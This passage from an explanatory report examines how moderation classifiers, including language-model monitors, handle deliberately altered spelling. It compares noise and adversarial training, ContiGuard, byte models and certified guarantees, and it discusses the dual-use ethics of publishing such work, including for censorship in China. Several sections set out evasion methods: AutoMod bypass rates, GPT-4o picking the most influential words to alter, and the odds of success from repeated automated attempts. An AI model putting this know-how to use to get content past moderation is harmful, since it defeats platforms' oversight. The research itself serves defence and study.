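Another option is to render the message as an image, as it would appear on screen, and pass it to a vision model or text-recognition software. Invisible characters then disappear, and a Cyrillic "a" looks the same as a Latin one. The image also preserves the visual layout that language-model moderators missed in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, by Yang and colleagues.

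But this method doesn't help with phonetic spellings or typing errors, because "nite" is still "nite" in a picture. It can also introduce mistakes, such as confusing a zero with an "O". In SinoGlyphBench, the test on altered Chinese characters, switching from text to pictures helped language models with look-alikes but made them worse at characters split into parts.

Pictures also take a lot of computation to process. A 60-character message is a list of 60 codes, but a picture of it has 12,000 pixels if each character takes up 10 by 20. The operator also has to draw the message in much the same font and layout that readers see, and these can differ between phones. It might therefore make sense to draw only messages that contain unusual characters or spacing.

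Some models get part of the benefit without drawing whole messages as images. RoCBert, a small Chinese model that combines the meaning of characters with their sound and appearance, scored 79.1% on the China Unicom test. The Qwen model that classified messages as written is about 90 times larger but scored 75.8%.

### Ten messages, before and after

Suppose the forum that bans all mention of cake uses a monitor that flags any message containing the word "cake". The operator adds a cleaning step that changes any word not in its dictionary to "cake" if the two are one edit apart. The step ignores capital letters and counts swapping two letters as one edit.

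| Message | Breaks the rule? | Flagged before cleaning? | Flagged after cleaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is cake in the kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More caek, please | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caake at four o'clock | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who is bringing the ck? | Yes | No | No |
| The umbrella opens at the harbour | Yes | No | No |
| The ferry to Kake is late | No | No | Yes |
| Our cade lamb is asleep | No | No | Yes |
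| Is the library opne today? | No | No | No |
| It rained all morning | No | No | No |
| I had soup for lunch | No | No | No |

The step adds two true positives, which raises recall from 20% to 60%. It also adds two false positives, "Kake", a town in Alaska, and "cade", an English dialect word for a lamb reared by hand. The operator could add both words to the dictionary, but only after someone had noticed the mistakes. The step still misses "ck" and "umbrella", which are too far from "cake".

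On a real forum, far fewer than half of the messages would break the rule. If 50 out of 10,000 did, and the cleaning step still caught two more of every five while wrongly flagging only one harmless message in 200, it would add 20 catches and about 50 false positives.

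## Can a classifier be trained or built to withstand altered spelling?

An operator can make a classifier less sensitive to spelling by training it on altered text or by choosing a different design. Neither approach needs cleaning software to guess the intended words first. Training works well against the kinds of alteration it includes but often fails against others. Some designs come with mathematical guarantees, but these cover only a few changes and suit long texts much better than short comments.

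### Random changes and worst-case changes

The simplest method is the one that researchers use for dialects, which is to misspell some training texts at random and keep their labels. In adversarial training, a program instead searches for the change that increases the model's error most, and the model trains on that. If *x′* is an altered text and *y* its correct label, the two methods have different aims:

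- random noise: minimise the *average* error on (*x′*, *y*) over random changes
- adversarial training: minimise the *largest* error on (*x′*, *y*) over all allowed changes

Suppose the forum that bans all mention of cake has a classifier that scores "More caek, please" at 0.90. It scores the same message at 0.85 with "cakke" and at 0.30 with "cqke". If training picks among these three spellings at random, about two thirds of the examples will be spellings that the classifier already handles. Adversarial training picks "cqke" every time, until another spelling scores lower.

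The search can take a lot of computation. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counted up to 33,742 one-edit versions of one sentence in a set of film reviews, and up to 85,686 in a set of news items. Attack programs therefore take shortcuts, such as ranking the words by their influence on the score and altering the most influential first.

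The worst change may also alter the meaning of a message. "Cade", a dialect word for a hand-reared lamb, is one edit from "cake". If the program replaces "cake" with "cade" and keeps the label, the classifier learns to flag messages that use "cade" to mean a lamb.

Le and colleagues reduced this risk by using respellings people had written. At least 50 Reddit commenters had used 82% of the variants the team's algorithm produced for a few offensive words, compared with 52% of those from a program that imitates typing errors by rule. After adversarial training on such respellings, BERT's precision on human-written ones was 3–14% higher than Perspective's. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from other differences between the two models.

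Training on random noise can also help. Tao and colleagues trained a BERT model to give a sentence and its misspelled copy similar vectors. With 10% of characters randomised, the model kept 59% of its performance on a sentence-similarity task, compared with 52% without the noise training. They also trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B on noisy film reviews. Its accuracy improved by 5% when 10% of the test text was corrupted and by 19% when 30% was, with no loss on clean text.

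### Does training on one alteration help with others?

Kang and colleagues trained each BERT detector on one kind of alteration and tested it on all nine kinds in DynEscape, their set of altered comments. The detectors did well on the kind they had trained on, but their accuracy on the other kinds dropped in almost every case, often to about the level of guessing.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which this training protected models well against the attack it used but less well against unseen attacks.

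The tokeniser may explain part of this, because it breaks "caaake" and "caek" into different fragments.

One remedy is to train a classifier on all known kinds of alteration together. When Kang and colleagues did this with BERT, its average accuracy was 85.88%. None of the nine existing detectors, which had no such training, averaged more than 65%. But new kinds of alteration keep appearing, and a model that trains on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. BERT trained sequentially averaged 78.26% after the ninth kind.

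### How ContiGuard keeps up with new alterations

ContiGuard, the detector that Kang and colleagues built, is a BERT classifier with additions meant to prevent this forgetting. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests what the message might mean and lists any signs that it is toxic.
2. BERT converts the message and these clues into two vectors, *m* and *c*. A small network compares them and chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The combined vector is (*m* + *wc*) / (1 + *w*), so the message always counts for at least half, which limits the damage from a wrong clue.
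3. During training, the system estimates how each number in the combined vector affects the scores for "toxic" and "not toxic". A number that moves both scores in the same direction does little to separate the two classes. The classifier learns to give a 50:50 verdict when it has only such numbers, and so to rely on the more discriminative ones. It also practises on vectors with every sign reversed, which is meant to strengthen the useful features.
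4. The system stores a few typical examples of each earlier kind of alteration and mixes them into later training. It also penalises the updated model for representing these examples differently from the previous version.

The table compares ContiGuard with simpler alternatives and with versions that lack one component. The scores were measured after training on all nine kinds of alteration, except for GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on any of them.

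| Detector | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ContiGuard | 86.47 |
| Without adjustable weights for the clues | 85.96 |
| Without the training on discriminative features | 85.71 |
| Without the penalty for representing old examples differently | 84.87 |
| Without stored examples | 84.67 |
| Without the language model's clues | 81.97 |
| BERT, trained on all nine kinds together | 85.88 |
| BERT, trained on one kind after another | 78.26 |
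| GPT-4o-mini alone | 69.50 |

ContiGuard's average accuracy was only 3.0% below its accuracy on ordinary text, which works out at about 89%. Its lowest score was 80.58%, on abbreviations. The language model's clues made the biggest difference, even though GPT-4o-mini was a poor detector of altered text on its own. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, after six kinds of alteration, the version without adjustable weights scored 87.16% and the full system scored 86.29%.

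ContiGuard beat the BERT model trained on everything at once by only 0.6 points. Its main advantage is that an operator can add a new kind of alteration without retraining on all the old data. Because the same program produced the training and test alterations, the 86.47% result does not show how ContiGuard would handle a tenth kind.

The test on *NoisyHate*, the collection of respellings written by people, is more informative about this. The best detector in the original study caught 67.2% of the sentences in the collection, and GPT-4o-mini caught 80.06%. ContiGuard did better than both. The test did not measure false positives.

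Kang and colleagues also tested a version that uses the language model's clues in training but not afterwards. It also beat GPT-4o-mini on NoisyHate and handles about 220 messages a second, or 19 million a day, but it forgets earlier training more easily than the full version. In one of the paper's examples, it detected a toxic comment containing look-alike characters but missed the same comment after training on inserted characters, while the full version still detected it.

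Training on a fifth of the data took about nine minutes for each new kind of alteration, and both versions did better on NoisyHate with 20–60% of the data than with all of it. But a fifth is still about 500 labelled examples, and collecting them after someone notices the new kind may well take longer than the training.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Another approach is to avoid word pieces. A character model reads "sonnig" and "sunnig" as lists of six letters that differ in only one. Byte models are similar but read the bytes that encode each character.

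In the test by Tao and colleagues, the character model CANINE kept 70% of its performance and BERT with noise training kept 59%, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. However, Perspective's results on DynEscape suggest that reading characters helps little with abbreviations.

The main drawback of character models is longer input. A 60-character English message is about 15 tokens for a typical word-piece model but 60 for a character model. An attention head compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons rises from 225 to 3,600. Some character models, including CANINE, reduce the number of comparisons by merging neighbouring characters after the first layers. Using bytes makes the input even longer in many languages, because the usual encoding takes two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters.

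*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte models also consistently struggle to match word-piece models in training efficiency and performance on later tasks.

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reduces the training needed by converting an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, instead of training a byte model from scratch. The researchers then trained the original and the converted models on altered texts from a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The best byte model got a robustness score of 69.93, and no other model scored above 69.00. After this training, the original did almost as well overall.

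The byte model had a much clearer advantage on texts with spaces between the characters. Its score rose from 48.78 to 56.07 with training, while the original model stayed at 46.59 even after ten passes through the training data. Spacing reduces a word-piece model's input almost entirely to single letters, which rarely stand alone in ordinary text. Switching to bytes might therefore help an operator little if users mostly make small misspellings, but it might help more if they often space out their words.

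### One code for many spellings

In 2020, Jones, Jia and colleagues proposed robust encodings, which replace each word with a code that it shares with its likely misspellings. The classifier receives only the codes. Unlike a spelling corrector, this method doesn't have to identify which word the writer meant. If "cake" and "caek" have the same code, the classifier receives identical input and must give the same answer, whatever kind of model it is.

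Misspellings of a word should nearly always get the same code, but words with different meanings should get different codes, and these two requirements conflict.

Soundex, a much older system for indexing surnames by sound, shows the conflict. As Le and colleagues describe it, Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the other consonants to digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. "Cake" and "caek" both become C200, but so do "cook", "cage" and "case", so a classifier given only the codes could not enforce the ban on cake without also flagging those words. Misspelling the first letter, as in "vake", changes the code.

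Le and colleagues extended Soundex to treat look-alike characters as the letters they resemble and to keep more of a word's first letters. Keeping two letters gives "cook" and "cake" different codes, but "cage" and "case" still share one. They used the codes to find respellings in 18 million sentences, not to protect a classifier. In that kind of search, a person or a second test can discard bad matches.

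### What a guarantee promises

Tests show only whether a classifier withstands the alterations that were tried. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the classifier's decision on a particular text.

One kind of proof starts from a limit on how fast the scores can change. Suppose that a single edit can never move any class's score by more than *L*. (Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant.) After *k* edits, the top score has fallen by at most *Lk*, and the runner-up has risen by at most *Lk*. If the margin between them was *M*, it is now at least *M* − 2*Lk*, so the decision can't change as long as

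2*Lk* < *M*

With a margin of 1.2 and an *L* of 0.25, each edit can reduce the margin by up to 0.5. Two edits leave a margin of at least 0.2, but three could reduce it to −0.3, so the guarantee covers up to two edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues were the first to calculate such a limit for edit distance, which includes insertions and deletions. They worked out how much each layer of a small network can amplify a change, and multiplied the results. This takes a few thousandths of a second per text, while checking every one-edit version of a news item takes about half a minute.

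In a network with ordinary training, the limit was too high to guarantee any decision on film reviews. One edit could in theory move the margin by between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured distance. When they forced the limit down to 1, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 86–89% to 63–67%. Another method pushed the limit close to zero and produced models that were nearly impossible to fool but useless, because they gave almost every review the same label.

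The table shows the share of texts for which the classifier's label was both correct and guaranteed. The researchers tried three versions for each task, and these figures are for the one that did best at two edits.

| Task | Correct without alteration (%) | Guaranteed against one character edit (%) | Guaranteed against two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.80 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| Film reviews, short extracts | 69.69 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
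| Film reviews, full length | 69.57 | 28.73 | 6.80 |
| Fake news | 98.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

The fake-news result comes from only 50 articles. On news topics, checking every one-edit version showed that 62.07% of decisions were safe, so the calculation guaranteed fewer than two thirds of those safe decisions. The method assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as possible, which rarely happens.

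Sentences with a guarantee were longer on average than those without one, which is a drawback for moderating short comments. The method also works only on a simple type of network that reads characters, not on models like BERT. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an overview of such guarantees ten years after they first appeared, describes this study as a first step towards applying them to language.

### Guarantees by voting

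Huang, Marchant and colleagues obtained guarantees for RoBERTa, a much stronger model, using CERT-ED, a method that works with any classifier. CERT-ED makes thousands of copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words in each, classifies the copies and takes a vote.

If someone has changed one word, every copy that happens to lose that word is the same as a copy of the original. With a deletion rate of *p*, all *r* changed words disappear from a share *p*^*r* of the copies. The other copies are the only ones that can vote differently, so no class's share of the vote can move by more than 1 − *p*^*r*. The decision is safe if

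1 − *p*^*r* < (top share − second share) / 2

Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the vote is 95% to 5%. The right side is then 0.45. The left side is 0.41 for five changed words and 0.47 for six, so the guarantee covers up to five. At this deletion rate, the guarantee could cover at most six changed words, even with a unanimous vote.

| Task | Average length (words) | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa (%) | Accuracy with voting (%) | Median guarantee (words) |
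|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 |

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. For spam, the average guarantee rose from 5.0 to 12.4 words, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But when the classifier had to rate reviews of restaurants and other businesses from one to five stars, both methods guaranteed less than one word on average and lowered accuracy from 69% to between 56% and 59%.

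Certifying one text took about 2 to 5 seconds on a high-end graphics chip, because it required 5,000 runs of the model. At 2 seconds each, one chip could certify 43,200 texts a day. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the CERT-ED guarantee in studying substitutes that need less computation than certificates but risk approving a text that the full calculation would not.

### Do the guarantees cover what people write?

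Abad Rocamora and colleagues' guarantee is measured in changed characters, while those of the voting methods are measured in changed words. Counting words suits respelling quite well, because a respelled word is one edit however many of its letters change. Adding a space inside a word counts as two edits, since it replaces one word and adds another.

There seems to be no good count of how many edits evasive messages usually contain, but the available examples suggest that a guarantee of two characters is too small. The instructions for NoisyHate's crowd workers include "countrrry" for "country", which is two edits in one word. The disguised tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected contained 17 non-Latin characters on average. DynEscape's program altered a fifth of the words, or 8 words in a 40-word comment, whereas the median guarantee for news items of about that length was two characters.

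A bigger problem is that many short messages can't have a correct guarantee. On the forum that bans cake, "I had cake for lunch" breaks the rule and "I had soup for lunch" does not, so a classifier that labels both correctly must change its decision when one word changes. A one-letter edit can also require a different decision if a member writes about a cade in the kitchen, because "cade" is one letter away from "cake".

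Voting would fail more obviously. With nine words in ten deleted, "cake" would survive in only a tenth of the copies, so the vote would probably label the message harmless. The method does well on spam and unreliable news because those texts contain plenty of other evidence.

*AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a stand-in for whether a change preserves meaning. A guarantee limited to respellings people can read would be more useful to a moderator, because it would not have to cover "soup". Robust encodings come closer to this, provided someone can predict which spellings readers will recognise.

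For short comments, training on all known kinds of alteration together currently looks like the best result for the effort, since plain BERT trained this way came within a point of ContiGuard. ContiGuard's additions make more sense for an operator who often has to add new kinds of alteration.

| Approach | Alterations covered | Accuracy on ordinary text | Cost | Need for updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
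| Training on random noise | Mainly the kinds in the training data | Little or no loss in most tests | Extra training only | Retraining for new kinds |
| Adversarial training | Mainly the attack used in training | May fall if the chosen changes alter the meaning | A search during training | Retraining for new attacks |
| ContiGuard | Nine kinds, including abbreviations | About 89% on DynEscape's comments | A language-model query for each message, or none in the fast version | A short round of training for each new kind |
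| Character and byte models | Changed letters and spacing, but not abbreviations | Often lower for the same amount of training | Longer inputs | Probably less often for misspellings |
| Robust encodings | Misspellings that share a code with the original | Falls as more words share a code | Low | New codes for spellings that don't fit |
| Guarantee from limits on each layer | Any one or two character edits, for some texts | 70–75% on news topics and film reviews | Thousandths of a second per text | None within the guarantee |
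| Guarantee by voting | Any change to a few words, mainly in long texts | 0.2 to 5 points lower on five tasks, over 10 on a sixth | 2–5 seconds per text | None within the guarantee |

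## Who gains and who is harmed when these methods are published?

A monitor that handles altered spelling well finds more of whatever its operator is looking for, such as threats on a gaming site or criticism of a government. Published research can help that operator, and research on how monitors fail can help the people being monitored. Researchers discuss these effects mainly in short ethics statements near the end of their papers.

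### What the ethics statements say

In their 2023 paper on dialects, Srivastava and Chiang name two risks. One is that others could use synthetic spelling noise to attack language models. The other is that if people developed a code language to avoid monitoring, an extension of the method might help models to read it, "enabling undesired monitoring" of those people.

The statement doesn't specify who would find the monitoring undesired. A fraud ring and a group of dissidents would both object to it, and a model that can read one group's spelling can probably read the other's.

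Aepli and Sennrich, whose method the 2023 paper builds on, saw no such problem. They wrote in their ethics note that the work did not "introduce any new models and related risks". The two teams used nearly the same procedure, so they disagree about what counts as a risk. Aepli and Sennrich considered only their own project, which involved no new data collection or annotators, while Srivastava and Chiang also considered what other people might do with the method. The broader approach seems more useful because the method takes only a few lines of code.

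Noise training could probably expose only some kinds of "code language". It helps a model recognise words that keep most of their letters, but it can't connect unrelated words such as "umbrella" and "cake". Large language models are a bigger threat to codes that give words private meanings, because they can learn many of a closed forum's meanings from ten example posts. Noise training itself most threatens people who hide by respelling words and people who write in a dialect that software reads badly.

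### Does publication help people evade moderation?

Shukla and colleagues found that simple alterations got most sensitive words past Twitch's AutoMod. They considered whether abusers might copy their examples, and concluded that such techniques "are already well-documented" and that anyone determined to spread hate on Twitch probably knows them.

Considerable evidence supports this view. Spammers were respelling words more than 20 years ago, and Le and colleagues extracted over 600,000 variants from text that people had already written. Publication can also help defenders. The misspelled insult that got past Perspective in 2017 became famous, and by 2022 it no longer worked. The random noise used in dialect research is particularly poorly suited to evasion because most of the words it alters make no difference to the classifier.

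Someone who knows that people respell words may still not know which kind of respelling works best against a particular product. The Twitch audit tested six kinds, and AutoMod's detection rate ranged from 0% to 42% across them. A user without those results would have to experiment, and each failed attempt could bring a warning or a ban.

Software can also take over the experimenting. Fillies and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the words that most influenced its own verdict, although a person then altered them. Attack programs in other studies do both steps. How much this helps an evader depends on how good the monitor is. If each new spelling has an independent chance *e* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

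1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

The first row of the table uses AutoMod's result in the spelling test, where 83% of altered sentences got through. The other rates are invented.

| Chance that one altered message gets through | Attempts for at least a 50% chance of success | Attempts for at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |

Automation adds almost nothing against a filter as weak as AutoMod was in that test, because anyone can make the couple of attempts needed to evade it. Few people would try 45 spellings by hand, but a program could. Automated search therefore becomes more of a concern as monitors improve.

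The real number of attempts is probably higher than in the table, since similar spellings tend to fail together. Platforms can also make repeated testing difficult. Twitch kept banning the auditors' bots, probably through its anti-fraud measures, and the auditors had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the work. An attacker who can download the classifier doesn't face this obstacle, which is a disadvantage of moderating with an openly released model.

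Fillies and colleagues point out that malicious users already use language models for phishing and political bots. A bot could send many messages and respell each one differently, which would deprive spam filters of the repeated misspellings they learn from.

The claim that publication adds little is therefore convincing for a list of common alterations or a script that adds random noise. It is weaker for a ranking of alterations by their effect on a named product, and weakest for working software that searches for the most damaging change.

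### Sound-alike words and censorship in China

People in China have long respelled words to avoid political censorship. PEN International's *China* (2024) describes how internet users replace characters in a banned phrase with others that sound the same or similar. The best-known example is "river crab" (*héxiè*), which sounds like "harmony" (*héxié*). After the Communist Party began promoting a "harmonious society" in 2004, people started to say that censors had "harmonised" a post, and "river-crabbed" came to mean the same thing.

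Chinese platforms generally automate censorship with keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, so changing one character can be enough to get a post through. On July 13, 2022, the social network Weibo announced a crackdown on sound-alike characters and other "misspelled words" that spread what it called harmful information. Weibo promised a better model for identifying keywords and invited users to report offenders, according to the translation in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*.

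That same week, people discussing bank protests in Henan province were writing "Helan", the Chinese name for the Netherlands, instead of "Henan". They called the provincial capital "Amsterdam" and bank deposits "tulips". A monitor that matches similar-sounding words might recover "Henan" from "Helan", but linking "tulips" to bank deposits would require a different kind of information.

On October 11, 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education announced a national campaign to standardise online language. According to the notice, reproduced in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, the campaign targets words with distorted sounds, forms or meanings, invented jargon and the abuse of obscure expressions. It focuses on prominent places such as home pages and trending-topic lists.

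*Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024), published in the state-run China Daily, reported that the campaign's official aim was a healthy online environment for minors. PEN International sees the campaign as an attack on the puns and code words people use to get round censorship. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* cites experts who think the target was the slang and abbreviations of younger users. The notice is broad enough to cover all of these. Many Chinese users who commented on a state-owned newspaper's post about it blamed government censors and the large platforms, according to China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship.

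### Could noise training help a censor?

Chinese censorship is moving from keyword searches by large numbers of human censors towards AI, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that this approach has a built-in weakness that scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its software, because people say nothing or use coded language that the software doesn't learn to recognise.

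Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, adds that foreign posts are only a partial substitute, because political discussion on Western platforms uses different language. In academic simulations, adding outside data did not make up for the shortage. Human censors therefore still decide ambiguous cases. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the state can't collect their coded language and train on it.

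Noise training could partly solve the censor's data problem. It appeals to dialect researchers mainly because a model can learn to read a variety of a language without any examples of it. A censor could likewise generate respelled versions of banned phrases instead of waiting for dissidents to write them. Random letter changes would be little use in Chinese, but a program could choose sound-alike characters from a pronunciation dictionary. This method still would not detect private codes, so Law's argument holds for "tulips" even if it fails for "Helan".

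Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, have trained a model to detect text messages that promote fraud, gambling or pornography even when the wording is disguised. They did not test political messages, but the procedure does not depend on the topic.

Huanqiu's *整治通过谐音变体传播不良信息,一站式“文本纠错”交给AI*, a promotional article, recommends AI "text correction" to platforms for finding sound-alike and variant characters. Its examples of evasive wording include a joke name for the Chinese currency. The article shows that a company is marketing spelling correction as a monitoring tool, though an advertisement is poor evidence that the product works.

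Publishing a new method also endangers people who have already posted, because a censor can run it over stored messages and their writers cannot go back and choose a safer spelling. In a comment on Language Log's post about Weibo, a reader named Michael Watts asks whether people have really beaten the state if it takes a week to notice what they posted under their own names. With a better model, the state could notice a post years after it was written. An ordinary moderator gains less from searching archives, because an abusive comment usually does most of its harm when it is new.

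Automated censorship also blocks harmless messages. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes a video celebrating the Communist Party's anniversary that Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked as a suspected violation. It also describes a WeChat blogger who complained of seeing no logic in which reader comments the software flagged.

The risk that Srivastava and Chiang describe is plausible, and China's government has an obvious motive, but none of this shows that a censor has used published research on spelling noise.

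### Dialects and minority languages

Noise training was meant to help dialect speakers, and it can make software much better at understanding them. Under censorship, though, people can benefit from writing in ways that software reads badly. In November 2022, residents of Guangzhou complained about COVID restrictions on Weibo in Cantonese, and Fortune (2022) reported that using Cantonese seemed to have helped some complaints evade controls. Mandarin-speaking censors may have trouble with Cantonese slang and wordplay.

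China Digital Times' *New National Covid Rules Spark Unrest in Guangzhou, Nerves in Shijiazhuang* mentions dozens of Cantonese complaints on Weibo. It also quotes Jean-François Dupré, who has studied Hong Kong's language politics and thought that avoiding Mandarin could get posts past censors "at least for some time". The evidence is anecdotal, because nobody outside Weibo knows how many Cantonese complaints its censors removed.

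Most people who write in Cantonese aren't disguising anything. Quartz reports that Beijing classes Cantonese as a dialect, while scholars such as Gina Anne Tam argue that it is a language and that the official label serves to promote a single national identity. In a footnote to their noise paper, Aepli and Sennrich also call the difference between dialects and languages "often political". If so, making software better at reading a dialect can have political effects too, which their ethics note does not consider.

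The evidence is more direct for minority languages. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, covers the monitoring of public opinion in these languages. ASPI researchers say in The Strategist, the institute's commentary site, that China's government funds and encourages work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, with the explicit aim of watching and restricting online speech. This extends to speakers outside China. The Human Rights Foundation, ASPI's partner on the report, adds Mongolian and Korean to the list and says the models increase the state's capacity to monitor audio and video as well as text.

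Academic researchers usually see better models for neglected languages as a way to include their speakers, so this is a clear case of dual use. It is not evidence about spelling noise specifically. Srivastava and Chiang tested only languages that share a script with the training data, while Uyghur and Tibetan are written in different scripts from Mandarin. Noise might still help a model trained on standard Tibetan to read informal spellings.

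Keeping dialect methods secret would probably be a poor defence. A wealthy state can pay its own researchers to reinvent a simple technique, but a small language community can't, so secrecy might hinder the speakers more than the state. This argument against secrecy is weaker for a finished model or a labelled collection of a minority's private posts, which would save a censor much more work than a description of the method.

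### Better reading without better judgement

A monitor that recognises an altered word must still determine how the writer is using it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They compared Perspective API with eight systems based on language models, four of which were built for moderation.

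The test set held 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming the writer also belonged to it. Chance and Chang used the majority judgement for each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed use.

No system agreed reliably with the communities. Across the three slurs combined, kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. If a system labelled half of the posts as reclaimed, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that it agreed with the majority on 65% of all posts. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have matched the majority on 59%, and only two systems did better, both with extra instructions. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

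WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so the result is better evidence of the danger of reusing a model for another purpose than of how well it does its intended job. Perspective also did badly, so platforms that replace it with a language model won't necessarily get worse results.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four systems and fell for two. Google's ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, though the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests it may have improved slightly.

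The audit has several limits besides its size. The community members often disagreed, and the systems' outputs differed so much that the researchers had to convert them to a common label. The paper also describes OpenAI's moderation service as returning scores, yet analyses written explanations from the service, so those results need checking.

Reviewing earlier work, Chance and Chang note that hate-speech classifiers tend to associate features of African American English, names of identity groups and reclaimed slurs with toxicity, whatever the context. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hartmann and colleagues in which most of the commercial moderation services tested flagged too much educational content, reclaimed language and speech opposing hate. These services often relied on group names such as "black". AutoMod made similar mistakes in the audit. In one dataset, about 73% of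 the harmless comments it flagged contained profanity.

None of these tests involved altered spelling, but they suggest what would happen if a monitor learned to recognise respelled words without learning to judge how they are used. Suppose that 100 abusive messages and 300 harmless ones each contain a respelled sensitive word. Among the messages in which the monitor recognises the word, it flags 90% of the abusive ones and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags none of the others. The monitor in the last row also judges context better, so it flags only 20% of the harmless messages in which it recognises the word.

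| Monitor | Abusive messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 30% of respellings | 27 | 72 | 27% |
| Recognises 90% of respellings | 81 | 216 | 27% |
| Recognises 90% and judges context better | 81 | 54 | 60% |

Better recognition alone triples both correct flags and false positives. The assumed 80% is not extreme, since AutoMod flagged at least 89.5% of harmless sentences containing sensitive words. Such a monitor would stop sex educators on TikTok and Instagram from getting around filters by misspelling words, but it would not fix the flagging of harmless posts that led them to do so.

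A platform that adopts noise training could reduce this harm by first measuring how its classifier treats harmless uses of the same words in ordinary spelling. Chance and Chang recommend such audits before a system is deployed. They also suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and giving communities a say in the policy. That would cost more, and reviewers often can't tell who the speaker is either.

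### What to release, and to whom

Researchers who find a weakness in a monitor have to decide how much to publish. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before making their code and data public. Fillies and colleagues, who call their work "inherently dual-use", published their results but restricted access to most of the material behind them.

| | Shukla and colleagues | Fillies and colleagues |
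|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | Code, data and results for each kind of alteration | An outline of the method, an example, and results for each strategy and model |
| Restricted | Little | Full data, prompts and code, which only vetted researchers can obtain |
| Main protection | Twitch could respond before others read the findings | Abusers get no ready-made evasive text or software |
| Main cost | Abusers can read the same results as defenders | Outsiders can't easily check the results or test other models on the same text |

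Warning a company before publication is standard practice for software bugs, where a single fix is often enough. It is less effective here. Twitch could add a few spellings to a list in a day, but it would have to retrain or replace AutoMod to make it robust to whole families of alteration. The warning was still worthwhile, because it took the researchers little effort and gave Twitch evidence it might not have had.

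The auditors also protected ordinary users by testing in streams that only the team could see. Their messages broke Twitch's terms of service, but the auditors relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case they say protects such research. Researchers without similar legal protection may be reluctant to attempt an audit, which would leave the public more dependent on companies' own figures.

Fillies and colleagues share their dataset only with researchers who have a documented agenda in safety, governance or harm reduction and who commit to handling the data properly. They also say they avoid publishing "recipes" for evasion. But someone who wanted to evade a monitor would probably learn more from the published tables, which show how well each strategy worked against seven named models, than from the withheld sentences, which are all false claims about COVID-19.

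They also make it harder to resolve errors such as the conflicting and duplicated thresholds in the paper. The team promises a "reproducible framework" in the abstract, but readers would need each model's answers to find out what went wrong. The team could publish those answers under item numbers, without the altered sentences. Outsiders could then recalculate the thresholds, and an evader would learn almost nothing new.

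Withholding software is easier to justify, because a program that finds and applies effective changes saves an abuser work on every message. But secrecy also harms smaller defenders. A volunteer who runs a forum depends on what researchers release, while a large platform can employ people to build its own tests.

Defenders can also use the findings without seeing the evasive sentences in the data. For example, Fillies and colleagues suggest that moderators benefit when abusers move from loose rewording to more formal codes, because abusers must then spend effort teaching the code to their audience.

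### What European and British law require

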